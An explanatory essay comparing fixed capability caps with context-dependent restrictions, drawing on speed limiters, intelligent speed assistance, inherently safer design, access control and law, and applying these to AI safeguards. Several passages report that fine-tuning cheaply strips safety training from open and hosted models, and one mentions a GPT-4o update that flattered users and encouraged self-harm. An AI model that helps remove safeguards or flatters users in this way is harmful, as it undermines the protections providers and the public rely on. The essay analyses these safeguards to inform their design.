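# Built-in capability caps and context-dependent restrictions as safeguards for AI

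## What is the difference between a built-in cap and a restriction that depends on context?

A built-in cap is a limit on what a machine can do that stays the same in every situation. A context-dependent restriction applies only in some situations, depending on facts such as the place, the user, the time or the purpose. Cars, drones and electric bicycles have both kinds of safeguard. So do artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose developers want them to help a chemistry student but not someone building a weapon.

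A car's built-in top speed applies on every road, while a speed limit depends on the street. Volvo Cars, for example, capped every new car at 180 km/h. That cap doesn't prevent speeding on a 30 km/h street, where the car can still travel at six times the limit. A cap of 30 km/h would prevent it but make the car useless on a motorway. Volvo also supplies a Care Key, which lets an owner set a lower top speed before lending the car to, say, an inexperienced driver. The owner can take account of who will be driving, but the lower cap still applies on every road.

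The other way to limit a car's speed is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which finds the local speed limit and then warns the driver or holds the car to it. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) said the most effective versions cut engine power at the legal limit, and expected every new car sold in the European Union to have some form of ISA by 2024.

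### The steps of a context lookup

A context lookup is the step in which a system senses or fetches the fact that its restriction depends on. It is part of a longer process in which the system senses the situation, consults a rule or a map, decides, enforces the decision, and allows an override. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, covers all of these steps and shows how each can fail.

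Sensing usually relies on a camera that reads road signs, satellite positioning, or both. The Commission requires the system to recognise a numerical speed sign within two seconds of passing it, but only if the sign is undamaged and clearly visible for at least one second. The requirement does not apply in fog, heavy rain or snow. A branch in front of the sign can be enough to prevent the system from recognising it.

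The system then consults its stored data, such as a map of limits or a catalogue of each country's signs. The result is the "perceived speed limit", which the regulation defines separately from the "applicable speed limit", the legal maximum on that road. Every context-dependent restriction acts on the perceived fact. If a town creates a 30 km/h zone in March and the car's map dates from January, the perceived and applicable limits can differ. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of the vehicle's life. They may charge for updates after that, but must keep the system accurate for fourteen years.

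ISA decides by comparing the car's speed with the limit it perceives, a rule that may be simpler than the law. Some national limits vary with the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. The Commission does not require ISA to account for these conditions and lets it assume the most common one. If a motorway limit drops in the rain, the system may keep applying the dry-weather limit.

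Manufacturers may choose a system that warns the driver or one that controls the speed. A system that controls the speed starts reducing engine power within 1.5 seconds. The Commission limited audible warnings to five seconds to reduce annoyance, and a driver can ignore the warning and keep speeding.

The last step is the override, a permitted way for the user to set a restriction aside. The driver can press the accelerator harder, or switch ISA off until the next start. An override makes sense when the earlier steps can be wrong, but a driver who just wants to go faster can use it too. The Commission has required manufacturers to report how much people drive with ISA switched off or overridden.

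The Commission tolerates a fair amount of error even when every step works as intended. To be approved, a system must identify the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and over at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. It can therefore pass despite being wrong for up to a fifth of the distance on urban roads, where the 30 km/h streets are.

A cap depends only on its threshold and its enforcement, so it can't fail because a car misses a sign or uses an outdated map. But the threshold can be wrong, as 180 km/h is for a residential street, and someone can defeat the enforcement. Motor1 reported in *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* that Heico Sportiv, a German firm that modifies Volvos, removed Volvo's cap soon after it appeared. This is an example of circumvention, which means defeating a limit without permission,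 either by changing the machine or by giving its lookup false information.

A vehicle can have both a built-in cap and a context-dependent restriction. Many lorries and buses have a fixed speed limiter as well as intelligent speed assistance (ISA), and European Commission rules suspend ISA close to the fixed limit unless a posted sign shows the road's speed limit.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

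A false positive is a legitimate use that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful use that it allows. ISA produces a false positive when an outdated map holds the car to 30 on a street where the limit is now 50, and a false negative when the camera misses a new 30 sign. Better cameras and more current maps would reduce both errors. Under Volvo's cap, every case of speeding in a town is a false negative, and better hardware cannot change that because the cap is the same on streets and motorways.

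A lookup may also return nothing. A safeguard fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it blocks it. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) fails open: when the system has no limit for the road, it shows the driver a signal, or a guess with a question mark beside it, and the warning stays off. That seems right for a car, since stopping whenever the limit was unknown would be dangerous.

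For AI services the choice is less obvious. Microsoft runs a content filter on AI models offered through its Azure cloud. It uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each request and answer and block those they rate as harmful. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the returned data includes an error message. Because the filter fails open, an outage could remove this safeguard for many customers at once. The filter can also make mistakes while it is running. Microsoft's guide to setting up such filters lists legitimate content that gets blocked and harmful content that gets through when a customer has left part of the traffic unscanned.

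In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out, but Anthropic took a fail-closed approach and disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it did this to comply with the order. Presumably the company could not quickly look up each customer's nationality. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the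 United States.

### Where the limit sits

Whether a limit depends on context is a separate question from whether it sits inside the artifact or on a server that somebody else runs. The phrase "built-in" makes the two easy to confuse. A drone's no-fly zone sits inside the drone but still depends on context, because the software compares the drone's position with a map. A limit on a server can apply regardless of context. For example, a provider can run an AI model without internet access for every customer and every task.

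*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which is about how developers can argue that a system is safe, sorts capability limits roughly by location. One group contains limits that come from design choices around the system, such as disabling a tool or a network. The other contains limits intrinsic to the system, including both inability and refusal. The grouping is sensible for working out which limits remain without the surrounding software, but it hides the difference between a model that lacks some knowledge and one that has the knowledge and withholds it in some conversations.

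The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values. A developer can build in a cap by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, for example by filtering the training data, so that the model lacks that knowledge in every conversation. Trained refusal also resides in the weights, but it depends on context. The same model may explain how a poison works to one user and decline when another mentions a victim.

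Other AI safeguards are outside the model's weights. Safety classifiers usually run alongside the model on the provider's server. A verified-user tier gives more capability to customers the provider has checked. For example, Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off its filters. A regional block refuses requests from certain countries.

| | Inside the artifact | On a server |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every situation** | A car that cannot exceed 180 km/h; a model without certain knowledge | A hosted model with no internet connection for any customer |
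| **Depends on context** | A drone's no-fly zone; trained refusal | Safety classifiers; verified-user tiers; regional blocks |

Where a restriction is located affects which facts it can use. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on defences for AI systems that take actions, calls a defence model-level if its decision depends only on information in the model and on the user's request, and system-level if it draws on information from outside the model, such as the person's identity, permissions or recorded consent. If a user says "I am a nurse", a model trained to refuse certain requests has only the user's word for it, whereas a server can check the claim against a staff register.

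Computer security has long used context-dependent checks, under the name attribute based access control. A draft of the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. If a nurse practitioner moves to another department and someone updates the staff register, the same rule no longer lets them view those records.

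### Who can change a safeguard after release

The location of a safeguard also determines who can remove it. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the most capable proprietary ones by only several months, so this difference matters for capable models too.

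The host of a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). It has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse an open release.

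Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour or knowledge. Most fine-tuning is harmless in intent. For example, a firm may adapt a model to its own documents or to a language that the developer neglected. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. They add that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits how many people can misuse them in this way.

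The four combinations are not equally effective once the weights are public. Safeguards on the developer's server don't apply to copies that users run themselves. The developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but users can switch it off. Trained refusal is part of the weights, so users can remove it by changing them. If the model lacks certain knowledge, users have to add it, which may be harder than removing refusal. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

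Hosting does not remove the problem entirely, because many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model for less than $0.20, and argues from it that restricting open weights does not fix the deeper weakness. The experiment shows that a closed model can be just as cheap to corrupt as an open one, but the two cases still differ because, as Toh and Jain in effect reply, a provider can detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the customer.

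### Three tests for a safeguard

The same three tests apply to speed limiters and AI classifiers, though the technologies have little in common. The first is how the safeguard goes wrong when nobody is attacking it, and whether it then fails open or closed. The second is who circumvents it, how often and with what result. The third is how it harms legitimate users, including through false positives and the burden of proving their identity.

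A threshold set in the wrong place has to count as a failure. Otherwise Volvo's cap would do well on all three tests, because it rarely breaks, takes some effort to remove and inconveniences few drivers, even though it has no effect in the 30 km/h street. The tests can also conflict. If Azure's filter failed closed, an outage would block customers' ordinary requests along with all the harmful ones.

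## What do safety engineering, computer security and law say about where a limit belongs?

Engineers, computer scientists and legal scholars debated where to put limits long before AI developers faced the question. Chemical engineers usually prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. Computer-security researchers have studied how checks on individual requests fail. Legal scholars have asked what people lose when a machine enforces a rule that they could once break.

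### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, England. It inspired Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI to give a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, this was the first clear discussion of inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard where possible instead of accepting and managing it. Kletz asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable or toxic materials, whether less dangerous materials would do, and whether processes had to run at high temperatures or pressures.

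The Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people, became a standard example. The gas came from an intermediate, a chemical the plant made and later used up. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* explains that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

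In his 2012 AIChE article *Inherently Safer Design*, the engineer Dennis Hendershot gives four ways to apply Kletz's idea. A designer can replace a hazardous material with a less hazardous one, keep a smaller amount of the hazardous material, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. In an early example of milder conditions, Alfred Nobel made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material, which made it safer to handle.

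Hendershot also sorts safety measures by what has to work for them to succeed. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as a wall around a tank, contain it without any device operating. Active measures, such as sprinklers and automatic shutdown systems, must detect a problem and respond. Procedural measures depend on people following rules and training. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable, though a plant normally needs all four. By this classification, intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is an active measure, and the version that only warns the driver also depends on the driver's response.

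Workplace safety has a similar ranking. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), puts eliminating a hazard first, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. NIOSH explains that the top three work better because they need little human interaction. According to an older version, elimination can be cheap while a process is still being designed but may require major changes once the equipment is running, which is a practical reason to consider it early.

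This seems to favour built-in caps, but not every built-in cap removes a hazard. Hendershot's test is whether someone could defeat a safety measure without changing the process. Volvo's 180 km/h cap fails that test because the engine is still powerful enough to take the car faster, so a tuning firm could remove the cap. A car with an engine too weak to exceed 180 km/h would pass. The equivalent distinction in AI is between a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and one that has it but refuses to share it.

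Designers can't always remove a hazard, because the dangerous property may also be the useful one. Petrol, for example, is valuable because it burns. Kletz accepted this, so he urged designers to try to reduce stocks of hazardous materials but did not propose banning plants with large stocks. AI developers face the same difficulty, because much of the knowledge that worries them is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

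Removing one hazard can also create another. Manufacturers once replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer. Reducing a hazard in one place can also increase it elsewhere, as when a factory that stores less chlorine needs more deliveries by road. For this reason, AIChE's article describes a process as inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards. A developer that removes a capability from an AI model should likewise ask where its users will go, because the overall risk may not fall if they switch to a less careful provider.

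### Checking each request

When a hazard can't be removed, the alternative is to check who wants to use it and for what. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposed eight principles for designing such checks. Fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and economy of mechanism are the most relevant to the choice between a cap and a context lookup.

A system with fail-safe defaults denies access unless the conditions for allowing it are met. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone accidentally left off a list of authorised users will complain, and the owner will correct the list, whereas someone left off a list of banned users will get in, perhaps without anyone noticing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit,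 which nobody can enter from outside and people inside may use only in an emergency.

AI safety classifiers usually have the opposite default and allow a request unless they rate it as dangerous. Users complain when a harmless request is blocked, but a dangerous one that gets through may go unnoticed, so a provider that judged its classifier mainly by customer feedback would probably make it too lenient.

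But denying access is not always safe, and it can help an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves treated denial of use, in which an intruder prevents authorised people from using a system, as a type of security violation. If a safeguard denies access whenever its lookup fails, anyone who can disrupt the lookup can shut out legitimate users.

Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. One unchecked route can defeat the safeguard, for example when a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud scans only part of the traffic to an AI model. The system also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. A cap that truly removes a capability avoids these problems because the capability is missing on every route and for every user.

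Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. A flaw that lets the wrong person in rarely shows up in normal use, because ordinary users don't attempt unauthorized access. Someone has to find it by inspecting the mechanism, which is practical only if the mechanism is small and simple. A fixed speed limiter compares the car's speed with one number, whereas intelligent speed assistance (ISA) may need a camera, a map and a catalogue of road signs. AI caps have less of this advantage. Nobody can read through a model's weights to confirm that they contain no dangerous knowledge, so developers have to test for it, just as they have to test a classifier.

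Attribute based access control (ABAC), which bases permission on facts about the user and the request, shows why people accept the extra complexity. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, finalized in 2014, a rule can use facts about the user, the file and the requested operation, as well as conditions such as time, location or threat level. A cap can't distinguish between requests in this way. Under ABAC, the owner of a file also doesn't need to know in advance who will need it, because the existing rules cover people who join later.

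The drawback is that every decision depends on the accuracy of the facts behind it. NIST's *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (2019) warns that wrong facts lead to inappropriate access, whether the cause is complacency, error, delay or malice. NIST also recommends storing a recent copy of the facts in case the original source is unavailable. This is a compromise between failing open and failing closed, but it risks relying on outdated facts. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of remembered results because a person's authority may have changed since the last check.

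### The gap between check and use

Even a correct fact can go out of date before the system acts on it. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check something that then changes before they use it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. For example, a bank's software might confirm that an account contains enough money for a payment, but the customer then empties the account from another device before the payment goes out.

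One remedy is to lock the account so that nothing can change between the check and the payment. Shortening the interval makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem. MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before use, which doesn't fix the problem either but limits the false sense of security that a check can give.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, have the same weakness. An agent may read a web page, plan its next step and then act after the page has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to study the problem. It tested three defences together: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked information had changed, and fusing separate tools. These reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*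 (2026), lists only two papers on this gap between checking and acting, one of which found the weakness in ten open-source agents that browse the web.

A cap has no gap between check and use because it doesn't depend on a fact that can change. For a context-dependent restriction, the gap matters most when an attacker can control the timing or when the system checks once and then acts for a long time. Revoking permission halfway through a task can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that letting a user finish with a sensitive file may be unacceptable, but cutting off access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work.

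### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also have to choose between fixing a limit in advance and leaving a court or official to judge each case afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the first approach, a rule such as "do not exceed 90 km/h", with the second, a standard such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed".

Kaplow argued that a rule, such as a speed limit, typically takes more effort to create than a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, because someone has to work out the right number. Standards typically take more effort to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would consider reasonable and the court has to decide each case. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore suit common activities such as driving, where lawmakers write the rule once and millions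 of people use it.

The distinction between caps and context-dependent restrictions differs from the legal distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. ISA applies different limits on different roads, but the authorities set those limits in advance, so it enforces a detailed rule. A classifier that blocks "dangerous" requests is closer to a standard, because a chemist may not know whether a question is acceptable until the classifier allows or blocks it.

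A simple rule can forbid harmless acts and permit harmful ones. Lawyers call these faults overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness, which correspond to false positives and false negatives. Adding exceptions can reduce both, but applying each exception requires knowing another fact. A cap that exempts ambulances, for instance, needs a way to identify them.

### Making a violation difficult

Rules and standards usually rely on people obeying the law or fearing punishment. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls this "fiat" and contrasts it with "structure", which makes the unwanted behaviour harder or less profitable. Cheng imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours steal them. The government could increase the penalties and have police watch a few baskets, or it could replace the baskets with steel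 boxes, which would stop nearly everyone without any policing.

US income tax is evidence that this can work. The law requires employers to withhold tax from wages, and other institutions to report what they pay out. Cheng cites government studies that consistently find far higher compliance for wages, interest and dividends than for income without withholding or reporting. Regulating a limited number of large employers is also easier than regulating every taxpayer. By the same reasoning, a government might prefer regulating a few AI developers to policing all their users.

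Structural laws don't stop everyone. A determined thief can cut open a steel box, but Cheng argues that the police can concentrate on the few people who try. This works less well for software, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the altered copy for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of models altered to disable their safeguards, which suggests that this is a serious limitation.

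Cheng also considers whether structure could weaken people's sense of responsibility. If speed controls operated on some roads, drivers might obey the limit there but speed more elsewhere. Cheng says more research is needed on how structure affects social norms.

### When breaking a rule is justified

A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital may have a good reason to exceed the speed limit. A police officer or judge can take this into account, but a fixed speed limiter can't. More generally, a machine that enforces a rule also prevents violations that the rule's authors would have excused if they had foreseen them.

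Cheng discusses a broader objection, that the freedom to break the law matters in a democracy. Under fiat, people can choose to disobey and accept the punishment, but structure removes most of that choice. Critics argue that this offends individual dignity and could make society less creative. Structure can also operate invisibly, and people who don't realise the state is controlling their behaviour are unlikely to protest.

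Cheng responds to the worry about invisible control by calling for greater transparency and public participation. Cheng largely concedes the objection about the freedom to break the law, and argues that society would need to give more weight to collective welfare. Cheng adds that fiat also threatens freedom, because when nearly everyone breaks a law, the police can choose whom to punish and may discriminate. These replies are reasonable for ordinary speeding, but they don't address the case of the injured passenger.

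An override lets drivers exceed a built-in speed limit when they need to, though impatient drivers can use it too. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a stricter option called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgement and discourages abuse. For example, a hospital could let doctors open restricted records in an emergency if they first enter a reason, which the hospital reviews later. This works best when the hospital knows who the doctor is and can punish misuse. It offers much less protection if the user is anonymous or if a single misuse could kill many people.

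Cheng is concerned with limits set by legislatures, but technology companies often restrict their products on their own initiative. Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, accepts that companies are sometimes morally obliged to do this, but argues that giving them unlimited authority to do so is incompatible with respect for users' freedom. Mills would permit guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse or, if the restriction is proportionate, to stop people from violating the rights of others. Under this test, a company might be allowed to block instructions for making a bomb but not lawful political opinions. Mills accepts that some people will misuse technology as a result, but considers liberty more important than preventing that misuse.

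### Comparing the costs

Whether a restriction is proportionate depends partly on how much legitimate use it blocks and how much harm it prevents. Suppose people use a system *n_L* times for legitimate purposes and *n_H* times for harmful ones. Blocking a legitimate use loses value *v*, and allowing a harmful use causes harm *h*.

For a cap, let *q* be the share of legitimate uses that need the capability it removes, and *b* the share of harmful uses that it blocks. Then:

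**Cost of a cap = n_L·q·v + n_H·(1 − b)·h**

For a context-dependent restriction, let *f* be the false positive rate and *m* the miss rate, which is the share of harmful uses that it lets through. Then:

**Cost of a context-dependent restriction = n_L·f·v + n_H·m·h + cost of outages**

If both safeguards stop the same share of harmful uses, 1 − *b* equals *m* and the harm terms cancel. Ignoring outages, this leaves *n_L·q·v* for the cap and *n_L·f·v* for the context-dependent restriction. The cap therefore does better only if *q*, the share of legitimate uses that need the missing capability, is smaller than *f*, the share that the restriction would block by mistake.

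Volvo's 180 km/h cap has a tiny *q*, but its *b* for speeding in towns is close to zero. A 30 km/h cap would make both high.

A false positive rate that seems small can still affect many people if harmful uses are rare. Suppose an AI provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Only about one in every hundred blocked requests would be harmful. Even if the provider cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier would block about ten legitimate requests for every harmful one.

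The table compares this classifier with three hypothetical caps facing the same million requests.

| Safeguard | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier with *f* = 1% and *m* = 1% | 9,999 | 1 |
| Cap with *q* = 0.1% and *b* = 99% | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Cap with *q* = 5% and *b* = 99% | 49,995 | 1 |
| Cap with *q* = 5% and *b* = 100% | 49,995 | 0 |

The cap is clearly better than the classifier when only 0.1% of legitimate requests need the missing capability, and clearly worse when 5% do and the cap stops no additional harm. In the last case, the cap blocks 39,996 more legitimate requests than the classifier and stops one more harmful one, so it is better only if that harmful request would do more than 39,996 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. That ratio would be hard to justify for a request for an insulting poem, but easy to justify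 for a request that could help someone start a pandemic.

The rates in the model can change, especially when people try to get around a safeguard. Attackers raise *m* by finding requests that a classifier misses, and anyone who restores a missing capability lowers *b*. The averages can also obscure how unevenly false positives affect customers. If most of the 9,999 false positives fall on a few thousand biologists, the classifier could make the service nearly useless to them while other customers hardly notice it. Sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, known as a fallback, can reduce the value lost with each false positive, but it helps less if the biologists need the more capable model.

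## Do speed limiters work better when they are fixed or when they follow the road?

Neither design is clearly better. Fixed caps on lorries appear to prevent some high-speed crashes, but they can't enforce a legal limit below the cap. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can help on streets with such limits, but most estimates of how many lives it would save come from models, and ISA gets the limit wrong often enough to put some drivers off using it.

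### Fixed caps on lorries

A lorry's speed limiter acts on the engine to stop the vehicle going faster than a preset speed. The European Union requires limiters on heavy lorries and sets the maximum at 90 km/h, while Ontario, Canada, allows 105 km/h. In the United States, new lorries come with a limiter, but their owners decide whether to use it. Many trucking firms do, partly because lower speeds save fuel and reduce wear on brakes and tyres.

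American firms can choose whether to use speed limiters, so researchers can compare lorries with and without an active one. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) used crash records from 20 fleets, with about 138,000 lorries and more than 15,000 crashes. Lorries with an active limiter had about a 50% lower rate of crashes that a limiter could have prevented or made less severe. The difference was statistically significant.

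The evidence is weaker for crashes of all kinds. Truckinginfo's *New study finds safety benefits of limiting truck speeds* gives the rates for 2007 to 2009 as 11 crashes per 100 lorries a year with limiters and 16.4 without. The rate with limiters was a third lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Firms that limit their lorries may also hire more careful drivers or give them easier schedules, so the comparison could overstate the limiters' effect.

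Britain made limiters compulsory for heavy lorries in 1993. By 2005 the rate at which they were involved in crashes had fallen by 26%, according to Hanowski and colleagues. British authorities concluded that limiters had played a significant role but acknowledged that other factors may have contributed. The researchers found no study that specifically measured the effect on long-haul lorries in Europe, even though limiters had been compulsory there for more than ten years.

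A cap can't prevent every crash that involves excessive speed. Hanowski and colleagues cite a US government study that classed 22.9% of large-lorry crashes as involving travel too fast for the conditions. Some of those lorries were probably travelling well below any plausible cap. A lorry that takes a wet bend at 80 km/h may overturn whether its limiter is set to 90 or 105 km/h.

Caps may also encourage speeding on roads where the limit is below the cap. In a survey of trucking fleets for the National Academies' *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, 88% of respondents thought it likely that drivers make up time by going faster on such roads. Cheng raised the same concern in 2006 about speed controls that operate only on some roads. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured speeds, and almost 96% of respondents said that limiters had not harmed safety or productivity.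 But if drivers behave this way, a cap moves some of the danger from motorways to towns, where more people are on foot.

### Why the United States dropped its plan for a cap

FleetOwner reports that in 2006 the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, joined the campaign group Road Safe America and others in petitioning the US government for a compulsory 68 mph cap on truck speeds. Ten years later, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a speed limiter rule for vehicles over 26,000 pounds, or about 11.8 tonnes. They withdrew it in July 2025 and gave their reasons in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025).

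The agencies had considered caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph, and expected the rule to save between 63 and 214 lives a year at 65 mph. Firms would have had to keep the limiter working for the life of the vehicle, a sensible condition because lorry owners, like e-bike owners, may want to raise the cap.

The agencies based these figures on the expected reduction in crash severity. A moving vehicle's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a lorry hits with about 25% less energy at 65 mph than at 75. The agencies could not estimate how the cap would change the number of crashes, so they left that out.

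The omission mattered because opponents argued that a cap would cause crashes, as impatient drivers stuck behind slower lorries took risks to get past. One limited lorry overtaking another could also block the road for a long time. If one lorry travels at 65 mph and another at 64, and the faster one has to gain 200 feet to overtake safely, this takes more than two minutes, during which the lorries cover about two and a half miles.

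Researchers disagree about how dangerous these differences in speed are. Hanowski and colleagues thought that the benefits of lower speeds far outweighed the harm. The National Academies noted that published studies link crashes both to speeding and to differences in speed between vehicles, and found little published data on how limiters themselves affect safety. FMCSA and NHTSA concluded that they could not tell whether a cap would lead to more crashes or fewer. They gave little weight to results from abroad because driver behaviour and the size and shape of lorries vary between countries.

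The agencies also pointed out that automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes, which would leave fewer for a limiter to prevent. Lower speeds would shorten the distance a driver can legally cover in a day. Over ten hours, a lorry at 65 mph travels 50 miles less than one at 70, so firms might put more lorries on the road to move the same goods. Small owner-operators could lose some profit.

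A fixed cap can also be too low for some roads. More than half the states have speed limits above 68 mph on rural interstates, so a 68 mph cap would have blocked driving that those states consider safe. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) would largely avoid these false positives because it follows the limit on each road.

When FMCSA asked for public comment again in 2022, more than 15,000 of the 15,638 comments included statements opposing the rule, and about 300 expressed some support. People who write to an agency are not a representative sample, but the response suggests that the plan had little support among those it would affect. FMCSA and NHTSA added that owners can still use the limiters already in their lorries.

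### Finding the limit with a camera and a map

ISA systems must handle several kinds of speed limit. In *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, an industry association guideline, van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) call a limit explicit if a sign shows it as a number. An implicit limit follows from a sign without a number, such as, in many countries, the sign at the start of a built-up area. A conditional limit applies only at certain times or in certain weather or traffic.

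Cameras work best for limits posted on signs, including temporary ones at roadworks that maps don't show yet. Maps can supply limits that apply without a sign, as well as those whose signs the car passed long ago or never passed. Most current systems therefore combine the two. The manufacturer must decide which to trust when they disagree, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

*Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems* (Unger and Schubert, 2018), a review for a group of European motoring clubs, examined German crashes related to speeding. In 44% of them, the limit depended on the type of location and was not posted on a sign, which suggests how often a camera alone would miss the limit. Yet of 16 cars with ISA that the safety-rating organisation Euro NCAP assessed in 2017 and 2018, only two used both a camera and a map.

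### Warning the driver or controlling the speed

Some versions of ISA warn the driver, and others control the speed. An intermediate version makes the accelerator pedal harder to press above the limit but still lets the driver speed. Unger and Schubert found that drivers were more willing to accept systems that interfered less.

This creates a trade-off, because systems that interfere more should save more lives. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist* (Peiris, Newstead and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that speed-controlling ISA could cut crashes in Europe by up to 30% and deaths by 20% if every vehicle had it. But only about half of American drivers would accept a system that actively slowed the car, according to survey results in the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from the IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers.

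EU rules require an override, which is meant to make the control tolerable to drivers. The RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* gives the example of a driver who has to speed up briefly to deal with a hazard ahead. Opponents of lorry caps often object that a limited vehicle can't accelerate out of danger when merging with traffic, and the override answers that objection.

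### Is ISA compulsory in Great Britain?

The EU's ISA rules apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, but not in England, Scotland or Wales, because they took effect after the UK had left the EU, as the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) explains. Press reports disagree about whether the rules apply in Britain. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes ISA as mandatory in new cars in the EU and the UK since 2024, and Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, says much the same.

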